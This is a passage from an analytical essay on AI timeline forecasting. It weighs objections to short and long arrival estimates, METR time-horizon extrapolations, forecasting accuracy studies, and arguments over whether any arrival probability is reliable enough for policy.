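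A more abstract objection is that very few centuries can be the most important one in history. Karnofsky gives this century a 15–30% chance of being the most important in one sense or another. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so his estimate looks far too high. He replies that most past centuries had tiny populations and hardly any technological progress, and that a 10% chance of founding a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries already averages 1 in 1,000 per century. By his own account, that average is still about a hundred times lower than his estimate. He justifies the difference with evidence that the present is unusual, such as the fact that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before. The objection bears on AI timelines only indirectly, since AI could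 arrive in an unimportant century, and a century could be important without it.

Another objection is that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two hundred years, while the AI Karnofsky describes might raise that to 100% a year or more. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable perspective and says it makes him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. He replies that growth has mostly accelerated over a much longer period. One projection of that acceleration puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, although its author warned people to read it loosely because the model can't fully accommodate even the industrial revolution.

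Karnofsky's essay is a good answer to someone who dismisses transformative AI this century, but a much weaker one to someone who doubts it will arrive by 2030. The case for very short timelines has to rest mostly on evidence from the last few years. Some of that evidence is strong. Signs that AI is already speeding up AI research, for instance, are much easier to explain if transformative AI is at most decades away than if it is thousands of years away, though they are less useful for deciding between 2030 and 2045.

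Karnofsky also distrusts these presumptions because they are so general. Somebody may live in the most important century, and a rule that would lead them to deny it is dangerous. A sceptic could answer that the same rule protects people in all the other centuries from a false alarm. Which consideration matters more depends on how much harm a missed warning and a false alarm would each do, and we can't learn that from the forecasting record.

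### Cowen and Alexander on "we have no idea"

Karnofsky emailed his case to the economist Tyler Cowen, who published it on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). Karnofsky didn't see how anyone could put the chance of transformative AI this century below about one in three, and said that specific arguments for a date after 2100 were "reasonably close to nonexistent". A lack of arguments for either a late or an early date isn't evidence for the other. But he also listed positive reasons, including expert surveys, Metaculus forecasts and estimates of the computing power AI would need. Cowen gave him the last word "for now" and offered no number of his own.

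A year later, Cowen wrote about uncertainty and AI in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, but his subject was existential risk, not timing. He argued that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble without truly radical technological change, and that AI was very likely to upset that. He doubted that anyone could foresee the results, since nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had much idea what would follow. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility" (meaning improbable, not far off in time), like every other future one might imagine, and concluded that we should go ahead.

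Scott Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, named the fallacy of saying that a situation is completely uncertain and concluding that it will be fine. Alexander added that people had reasoned the same way about AI timelines for years, going from "no idea when" to "not soon". He thought they had turned out to be wrong, because GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI". Plenty of people would dispute that description of GPT-4, but the inference would be bad even if AI took another century.

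Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three reconstructions. All of them have a counterpart about arrival dates.

Perhaps Cowen meant that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill humanity, so the estimated risk from AI should stay very low without a strong case for raising it. Alexander replied that the base rate depends on what one counts. None of a hundred major inventions wiped out humanity, but by his rough count a more intelligent successor species has appeared a dozen times, and each time it wiped out its predecessor. Estimates of when transformative AI will arrive also depend on what one counts. About a thousand decades have passed since farming began, and none produced transformative AI, which suggests a tiny chance for the next one. Counting only the decades since 1956 leaves seven, and counting only those in which the world's richest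 companies spent heavily on building AGI leaves one, which isn't over yet. A sceptic may have good reasons for counting all thousand decades but needs to explain them.

Treating every possible outcome as equally likely makes the chance of extinction depend on how many outcomes we list. If extinction is one of a hundred, it gets 1%. Alexander imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us or colonise Venus, and we could make the danger look as small as we liked by thinking of more harmless motives. Dates raise the same problem. If a sceptic treats AI as equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years, the next ten have a 1% chance. If she instead divides the future into less than ten years, tens of years, hundreds and thousands, and treats those four periods as equally likely, the next ten years get 25%, even though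 she has learned nothing new about AI.

The remaining possibility is that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compared this with doctors saying early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was "no evidence" of human-to-human spread, when nobody had studied the question. The rule gives absurd results for arrival dates. Nobody can prove that AI will arrive in the 2030s, the 2040s or any later decade, so the rule implies that it will never arrive. Nobody can prove that AI won't arrive in the 2030s either, so the rule would also give that outcome a probability of zero.

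Alexander's rule that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50% is also hard to apply to AI timelines. If we gave 50% to both "AI by 2030" and "AI by 2040", we would leave no chance of AI arriving in the decade between.

Cowen answered briefly in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), calling Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored his critical point that AI is "happening anyway", as well as competition with China and the possibility that we can't do more for safety until we see more progress. Alexander had said little about these points, but they are reasons to go ahead whatever the risk is, so they don't support a low estimate of it. Cowen also mentioned Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. If we face that kind of uncertainty, it undermines calling an outcome improbable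 as much as calling it probable. Alexander responded, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* records that the dispute was partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood the original essay.

### When "not yet" is a good default

Alexander accepts some defaults. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects that it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. We can presume that a volcano won't erupt next Tuesday for much the same reason. These low estimates are justified because we know a lot about how often such things happen. The claim that nobody knows when AI will arrive doesn't give us that kind of knowledge.

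A sceptic about early AI can offer positive evidence for later dates, such as the gap that Naam reports between benchmarks and real work, and the long stability of economic growth. Others argue that language models can't learn new skills efficiently enough to become AGI, so someone must first discover a better method and then turn it into a working system. This can take decades. Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of backpropagation, the procedure that trains modern neural networks, in 1970, and AlexNet, the network that convinced most of the field, came in 2012. It can also take only a few years, as OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 and ChatGPT in 2022.

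Evidence like this supports a lower estimate, but usually not a negligible one. In online debates, some sceptics have put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%. Suppose such a sceptic admits a 5% chance that she is wrong about language models, and a 10% chance that AGI will arrive by 2032 if she is wrong. Together these imply a 0.5% chance of AGI by 2032, at least five times her estimate, without counting any new method. To stay under 0.1%, she has to be almost certain about a technical question on which well-informed people disagree.

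Positive evidence for a late date can also turn out to be wrong. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Misha Belkin recalled that around 2010 researchers thought they understood the theory of machine learning reasonably well, and that it suggested such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". This was a proper reason to expect a late date because it was a claim about how learning works that evidence could, and did, overturn.

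When there is little evidence on either side, the conclusion depends mostly on the starting point. Ben Garfinkel makes this point about the risk from misaligned AI, not about when advanced AI will arrive. He sometimes gets the sense that very worried people start near 50% and wait for evidence to lower their estimate, while he starts low and needs to be persuaded to raise his. He thinks it is unclear how anyone should choose between these starting points. A low one can be reasonable, but it is a judgement about AI, and a sceptic who relies on it should defend it like any other.

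The burden of proof also depends on how confident the claim is. Someone might start with a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years. To become 90% sure that it will arrive by then, she would need evidence 81 times as likely if it will as if it won't. To become 99% sure that it won't, she would need evidence 11 times as likely if it won't as if it will. From that starting point, the confident short-timeline view needs stronger evidence, but a sceptic still can't justify 99% confidence by pointing out that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.

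## Whether short-timeline claims are long-range forecasts

Some people who expect AI soon say they aren't making a long-range forecast. They measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend by a few years. They argue that the record of forecasts made decades ahead has no bearing on this. They think it counts against a sceptic who says "not before 2060", because that is a claim about the next three decades.

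Benjamin Todd takes roughly this view in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he updated in October 2026. He began writing about AGI in 2014, when AGI within five years seemed very unlikely. He now writes, "Simply extrapolating existing trends 1–5 years ahead could get us there."

This argument works only if forecasts are much more reliable over a few years than over decades, and if forecasting the arrival of transformative AI takes only a short extrapolation from something people have measured.

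### Accuracy at five, ten and twenty-five years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored 25-year forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected, the last of which came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave probabilities that particular countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

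The table gives Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The last column shows the score from giving every country the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and distance | How often the change happened | Forecasters' score | Score from the true average |
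|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On both topics, the forecasters' error more than doubled between 5 and 25 years. Part of that increase arose because more happens in 25 years than in 5, and forecasting is easier when almost nothing happens. Comparing their error with the last column corrects for this. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the column's at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth lower at 25 years, so they had lost most of their advantage. On nuclear weapons, their error was still 30% lower at 25 years.

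The subject of a forecast affected its accuracy about as much as its time horizon did. The 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons were as accurate as the 10-year forecasts about borders, on questions where change was about equally common. Specialists in nuclear proliferation also beat the other forecasters, while specialists in border disputes did not.

In Tetlock's older results, forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, even between one and five years, and experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation when predicting changes in leadership, policy and economic conditions. For AI, this favours people who extrapolate current trends over people with a theory about why those trends will change. It also means three to five years is far enough ahead for experts to do badly.

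The 2023 study is small, and its forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and AI is not slow-moving. A claim that transformative AI is near is a prediction of change, and those were the riskier predictions in this study. When forecasters called a change more likely than not, it typically failed to happen about a quarter of the time, but the figure was 45% for non-specialists on nuclear weapons.

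### How METR measures the time horizon

People most often extend the trend in the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR hires skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

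A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's success rate also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being half on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

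The estimated speed of the trend depends on the starting date and the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Expanding the set reduced it to 131 days by lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for new ones. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

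In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often, and it has few of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Anyone who extends the trend today therefore starts from a point METR can't measure well.

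### One extrapolation with two doubling times

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 31 times as long. If the horizon doubles every d days, the wait is:

d × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

For a month-long task this comes to almost exactly five doublings. The table below uses the fastest and slowest of METR's doubling times. Its second row starts from Todd's figure of three hours at 80% reliability in September 2026. The same doubling times are assumed for that row because METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

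| Task length and success rate | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% | February 2027 | July 2028 |
| One month, 80% | February 2028 | October 2029 |
| One year, 50% | December 2027 | Mid-2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the projected date for month-long tasks by 17 months and the date for year-long tasks by two and a half years. Requiring 80% reliability adds about another year. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and at the slower doubling rate, that uncertainty alone could bring the dates forward by eight months or push them back by six.

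The fast rate has done better so far. Starting from Opus 4.5, it implied a 16-hour horizon in April 2026, while the slow rate implied October. METR ran into its 16-hour limit in May. This is only one test over half a year, so it is weak evidence.

Even at the slow rate, AI would be able to complete year-long software tasks by about 2030. People who expect transformative AI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2070 therefore disagree mostly about what completing such tasks would mean, not about the doubling time.

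### The end point isn't on the graph

Transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, so nobody knows what time horizon it would need. Todd thinks a model that can do month-long tasks in METR's suite "may well be close to the productivity of a human ML [machine learning] engineer", and that companies could run millions of copies. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about how AI research works that METR's trend can't confirm.

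Todd's extrapolation from revenue has the same gap. The leading AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, and this has more than tripled annually for four years. If that growth continues, revenue will reach $10 trillion around 2030, a level at which he thinks AI could probably do most remote work. He calls the $10 trillion an order-of-magnitude guess, since $1 trillion seems too low and $100 trillion too high. If revenue tripled each year, it would pass $1 trillion in late 2028 and $100 trillion in early 2033, so the date would be uncertain by about four years even if we knew the growth rate exactly.

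People with short timelines have a good reply to part of this. When something grows exponentially, even a large error about the threshold changes the arrival date only slightly. If transformative AI needs a time horizon ten times longer than Todd thinks, it arrives about ten months later at the fast rate, or 21 months later at the slow one. Neither delay would move a forecast from 2028 to 2060. But this reply works only if being able to complete software tasks of some length is enough for AI to be transformative. If transformative AI also needs an ability that METR's tasks don't test, AI could pass all of them and still be far from transformative.

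### Whether benchmark success carries over to jobs

METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. The people it times are like new hires or freelancers with little background knowledge, so an experienced employee would probably do the same work faster. Most jobs also involve other people and have no automatic test of success. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

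The tasks are also nearly all about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looks at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, though the data are often weaker. METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If one kind of work lags behind software by a factor of 100 and improves at the same rate, AI reaches a given horizon in that work 1.6 years later than in software with the fast doubling time and 3.6 years later with the slow one.

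A delay of a few years would make long timelines only slightly more likely. A slower rate of AI improvement on messy work would matter more, and Todd's own best case against early AGI gives a reason to expect it. Companies now train AI largely on problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, and ill-defined projects that last for months don't have such answers. Suppose coding is half of a software engineer's job and the other half is working out what to build and coordinating with colleagues. If AI makes only the coding ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long as before, so the engineer gets about 1.8 times as much done.

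Todd replies that METR has measured similar rates of progress on its messier tasks. He also quotes Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds. In January 2026 Griffin complained that AI's work was "all garbage" after the first few sentences. By May he said AI agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with master's degrees and PhDs in finance weeks or months. But Griffin is one employer in one industry, and Naam found that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. More measurements of AI doing real work could settle much of this disagreement within a few years, while a disagreement about 2060 can't be settled that soon.

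### How many steps have to go right

Short timelines usually depend on a chain of events: investment in AI continues, the trend holds, success on benchmarks carries over to AI research, automated research speeds up progress, and the resulting systems can do other kinds of work. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, an essay on the early results of a forecasting tournament, points out that even short-range forecasts multiply conditional outcomes. Long-range forecasts multiply so many more that trying to keep track of them feels futile.

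This is a serious problem for anyone who is nearly certain of a date, but a much smaller one for someone who puts 30% on the next few years, because the chain gives about the same probability. A failed step usually delays transformative AI without ruling it out, and there may be other ways to get there. The 33% is the chance of one particular sequence of steps happening on time, so the total chance of early arrival is somewhat higher.

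The sceptic's forecast has a chain of its own, because "not before 2060" requires AI researchers to fall short in every year until then. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for a risk that stays constant, where f is the chance in each period and T is the number of periods:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 5% chance in every five-year period from 2027 to 2060 adds up to about 29%. So a sceptic who gives 5% to the next five years and under 10% to the whole period must think the chance soon drops to about 1% every five years. She could have good reasons, such as slower growth in computing power, but she has to state them. People tend to get this wrong without noticing. In the 2023 study, most forecasters who put at least 10% on a change within five years raised that figure too little for the longer periods.

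### "A few years away"

People are understandably tired of hearing that AI is a few years away. Elon Musk has said almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year off, and AI companies have a financial interest in seeming close to their goal. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei said that within two or three years, AI might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In January 2025 he expected "powerful capabilities" in two or three years. These are different milestones, so the second forecast doesn't prove the first one wrong, but it is difficult to show that a forecaster is wrong when they keep moving on to harder milestones.

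One useful check is whether the predicted date gets later as time passes. *The case for AGI by 2030*, an earlier version of Todd's article, extended the trend to projects lasting several weeks by 2028. His October 2026 version expects roughly month-long tasks in 2028, so his date has hardly moved. Demis Hassabis's estimate moved later and then earlier again. It was 2028–2030 in January 2025, 2030–2035 in December 2025, and 2028 or 2029 most recently.

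Amodei has made at least one prediction with checkable dates. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued in January 2025 for limiting China's access to advanced chips. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes him as saying that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

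By December 2026, half of those two years had passed and the prediction hadn't come true. Todd wrote in October that AI still couldn't do most jobs. The prediction could still come true in 2027, since Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance in November that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it doesn't, Amodei will have been wrong about the most likely time, but how wrong depends on whether "most likely" meant, say, a 90% chance or only that no other two-year period was more likely. In January 2026, he said that if the exponential continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. That sounds more confident, but it is harder to check because it has no date and comes with a condition.

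### Where the short-range part ends

A measured trend can support a forecast only while its causes continue. Todd expects computing power for AI to keep roughly tripling each year until at least 2028, and then to run into limits. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, may be able to supply only enough of them from 2029 for world chip production to grow by 20% a year. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a bit over 50% a year, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five. Today's doubling times therefore can't support a forecast for 2035.

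A forecast that AI will complete month-long, well-specified software tasks by about 2028 is short-range. The record of forecasts made decades ahead is of little use in judging it, and the best reasons for doubt are METR's own caveats about its data. But the claim that such systems would then quickly transform civilisation doesn't extend any measured trend. It depends on events that have never happened, so even a horizon of a few years doesn't make it reliable. Todd allows for this uncertainty. Leaving aside a major pause, he puts about 40% on transformative AI in the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else, and he says these figures can easily move by 25 points depending on the day.

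Sceptics can make short-range forecasts too. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* states one in its title and supports it by citing the mistakes AI systems were making at the time and what looked like slow progress. The record of long-range forecasting is no more evidence against this claim than against Amodei's, and in 2030 we will know whether it was right. But today's systems' mistakes are very weak evidence for "not before 2060", which is a long-range forecast.

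## The argument that no arrival probability is reliable enough for policy

Some people think nobody knows enough to give any probability of arrival, whether high, low or in between, that a government should act on. Their objection applies both to someone who says "by 2028" and to someone who says "not before 2060", since both expect governments to plan around their dates. It also applies to someone who responds to doubt by widening her distribution, because she still ends up with one probability for the next ten years and expects governments to plan around it.

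Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their paper is about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, rather than estimates of timing. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to forecasting as an academic activity, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander that people can put probabilities on unique events. They argue that a state owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one unless the forecaster can explain where the number came from.

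### Where a reliable probability could come from

Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by about 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny risk, but it would cover only current technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

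A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. They can also calculate roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. We have no comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

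That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which we might trust if she had a good record. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero.

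Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to decide whom to believe, because scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster got the better Brier score.

### What carries over to arrival dates

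The lack of a reference class is also a problem for timelines. The 8% chance of AGI by 2036 that Holden Karnofsky cites comes from Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson chose some of his inputs by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies and with inventions that transformed work and society. Other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%, an 18-fold range, whereas the insurer's answer might change by a fifth.

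Timelines also lack an accepted theory. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is that several forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume it needs about as much computation as a human brain, then make further assumptions about how much a brain does. In Epoch AI's 2023 review of timeline models, those that modelled AI development in detail gave earlier dates than those that relied on comparisons with past cases. METR's newer measurements don't provide the missing theory.

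The argument about scoring is much weaker for timelines. Nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction, but people could probably tell if transformative AI arrived by 2036. The probabilities in dispute are also rarely as small as one in a million. If one forecaster correctly gives a 20% chance to some type of event and another gives 40%, the first has about a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score after 60 independent events. Transformative AI will arrive only once, so forecasters have to be tested on other predictions, such as those about benchmarks or revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well in future.

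They worry more about how people define the milestones. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed, but only because the question was about graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science, and exam results don't show whether AI will replace workers. When a milestone is unclear, a late date for it is as hard to interpret as an early one.

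Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that forecasts can be useful even without a clear reference class. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 9 February 2022, Al Jazeera published an article called "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Two days later the Metaculus forecast rose to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good result, but it is a single case, forecast only weeks ahead.

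Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of the risk are too high, partly because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The same selection could make researchers' forecasts of arrival dates too early. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because people were using high estimates to argue for restrictions, and they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. That makes sense in a debate about restrictions. But a government could also use a late date to justify a policy, such as putting off all preparation until the 2040s. If arrival probabilities are too unreliable for policy, it can't rely on them for that decision either.

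### Holding a range of probabilities

Tyler Cowen mentioned Knightian uncertainty in his dispute with Alexander. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from ordinary risk. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, from Harvard Law School, gives the example of people who know an action could have five bad outcomes but know almost nothing about how likely each one is.

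Reasoning with no probabilities at all is hard, so some philosophers use imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, Seamus Bradley compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion and together represent what one person believes. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought declining to give a number could be "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary.

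Suppose an official's range for transformative AI within the next ten years is 2% to 60%. One member of her committee says 2%, another says 60%, and the rest are in between. Let "soon" mean that arrival within ten years is more likely than not, and let "far" mean that it has less than a 10% chance. The member at 60% accepts "soon" and rejects "far", while the member at 2% does the opposite, so the official can't assert either. She also can't report the midpoint, 31%, because she thinks she has no grounds for any single number. Her range still rules out some estimates, since every member of the committee would reject both a 90% chance and a 1% chance.

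*Imprecise Probability I*, a forum post, treats the ends of such a range as buying and selling prices. The official would pay up to $2 for a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives within ten years, and she would sell the ticket for $60 or more. At $30 she would do neither. If she had only widened her probability distribution, she would still have a single price at which she would either buy or sell.

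The official can still learn from evidence. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is near as if it isn't would move the member at 2% to 17% and the member at 60% to 94%. She could then reject "far", though she still couldn't assert "soon". A person who claimed to know nothing, and so included every probability between 0 and 100%, could never reject "far", because however strong the evidence was, some members would have started so close to zero that they stayed near it.

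Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates ignorance from chance in another way. In the paper's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. A guess based on the sides you had seen would be 1/3. Once you had seen every side, all three numbers would be the same.

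A probability on its own doesn't show how much of it comes from ignorance. In Lohn's system, a 25% chance of catastrophe could mean that an expert is 25% certain it will happen and 75% certain it won't, or that she is 0.1% certain it will, 0.3% certain it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Similarly, an expert who gives a 25% chance of transformative AI within ten years might have good evidence that it is further away, or hardly any evidence at all. If she were only 0.1% certain that it will arrive by then and 0.3% certain that it won't, its arrival would be 99.7% plausible, because only the 0.3% counts against it. Lohn thinks that such high figures could motivate "more aggressive policy action", which is nearly the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor want from admitting ignorance. He also concedes that his system has several ways to combine experts' answers, that some of them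 give paradoxical results, and that the answers may be no more accurate than ordinary probabilities.

### How people talk past each other

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo says many arguments about AI go wrong because people follow different conventions for reporting their beliefs. Under "inside view norms", they report what their model implies. Under "Knightian norms", they first adjust for flaws in the model that they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine any future in which humans cooperate with aliens would give such cooperation almost no chance under inside view norms, but perhaps 20% under Knightian norms.

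Ngo imagines someone who says he is 90% sure that AI threatens human survival. His listener asks how he can be so sure about something unprecedented. He answers that he has thought about it a lot and sees very few ways for humanity to survive. She replies that nobody can forecast that well, and both get frustrated. She wanted to hear his argument, but they spent the conversation on whether anyone could be that confident.

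The same thing can easily happen when one person says "AGI by 2029" and another says "nobody can know that". Ngo advises people to describe their models instead. If the first person says "I can't see what would stop this trend before 2029", the second can still ask about the trend, however doubtful she is.

Narayanan and Kapoor were misread in a similar way. They accepted that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but objected that these particular probabilities are too poorly justified for governments to use. The notes for the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), which came out about a week after their essay, nevertheless describe the essay as "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology".

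Ngo also describes a habit that can turn doubt into a late forecast unnoticed. He thinks the best way to report Knightian uncertainty is to give three numbers, for yes, no and unknown. Suppose someone gives 20% to transformative AI within ten years, 30% to later or never, and 50% to "I don't know enough to say". In practice, people tend to give only two numbers, adding the unknown part to whichever answer they think doesn't carry the burden of proof. If this person thinks the burden is on "within ten years", she will report an 80% chance of "later or never". With the same knowledge, she would report a 70% chance of "within ten years" if she thought the burden was on the other side. Ngo calls this habit "pretty unprincipled", and it is one reason he advises against giving probabilities at all on subjects like this.

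Some of the disagreement is real, though. One commenter on Ngo's post suspected that people often differ about how much Knightian uncertainty is justified, even when they express themselves clearly. Another wanted anyone who invokes it to explain why this subject is unpredictable, and to apply it consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to the charge of inconsistency, because they also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, to which Hickman responds by asking "by how much?"

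### Whether every budget contains a forecast

The main reply to this view is that a government can't avoid giving some dates more weight than others. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if transformative AI arrives within ten years, but would otherwise be useless. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of arrival in that time is above 10%. A government that turns it down because "nobody knows" makes the same choice as one that is confident the chance is below 10%. A commenter on Ngo's post made this point about regulation, saying that if uncertainty leads him to oppose it, he is implicitly favouring the possible futures in which he would be better off without it.

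People who reject arrival probabilities can answer that some decisions are the same across the whole range. If the programme would prevent $100 billion of damage, it would pay for itself at any chance above 1%, so every member of the official's committee would approve it. If it would prevent only $1.5 billion, the chance would have to be above 67%, and they would all reject it. Planners can also do without probabilities, for example by choosing the option with the least bad worst case. But her committee would be split over any programme that prevented between about $1.7 billion and $50 billion of damage, and she would have to favour some members over others or find another rule.

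A person's decision alone also doesn't show what probability they assign. A jury may acquit a defendant it thinks is probably guilty, because it considers convicting an innocent person much worse than freeing a guilty one. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor can oppose restrictions on AI without believing that the risk is small. They want governments to adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible.

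A reader commenting on their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. The question applies to timing too. If every preparation must be worthwhile even with AI a century away, the government will in practice plan for late arrival. That requirement might be acceptable for a ban on releasing open models, which takes something away from people now, but it is harder to defend for a modest research budget.

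Giving up single probabilities can lead a government to do more. The computer scientist Joe Halpern, who reviewed Davidson's report, objected to its use of a single probability measure. Such a measure assigns heads a 50% probability both for a coin we know is fair and for a coin we know nothing about. He preferred a set of weighted probability measures and a decision rule that limits how much we might regret our choice.

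Davidson replied with an example in which five opinions have equal weight. According to four of them AGI is far away, and according to the fifth it is near. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. On average, investing is worth only 0.6, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But not investing leaves her 2 worse off than investing if AGI is near, while investing leaves her only 1 worse off than not investing if it is far. Someone who wants to minimise her greatest possible regret therefore invests. Under Halpern's rule, she wouldn't invest if the opinion that AGI is near had less than half the weight of each of the others, so she still has to decide how seriously to take each opinion.

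## What widening a distribution does to the chance of early arrival

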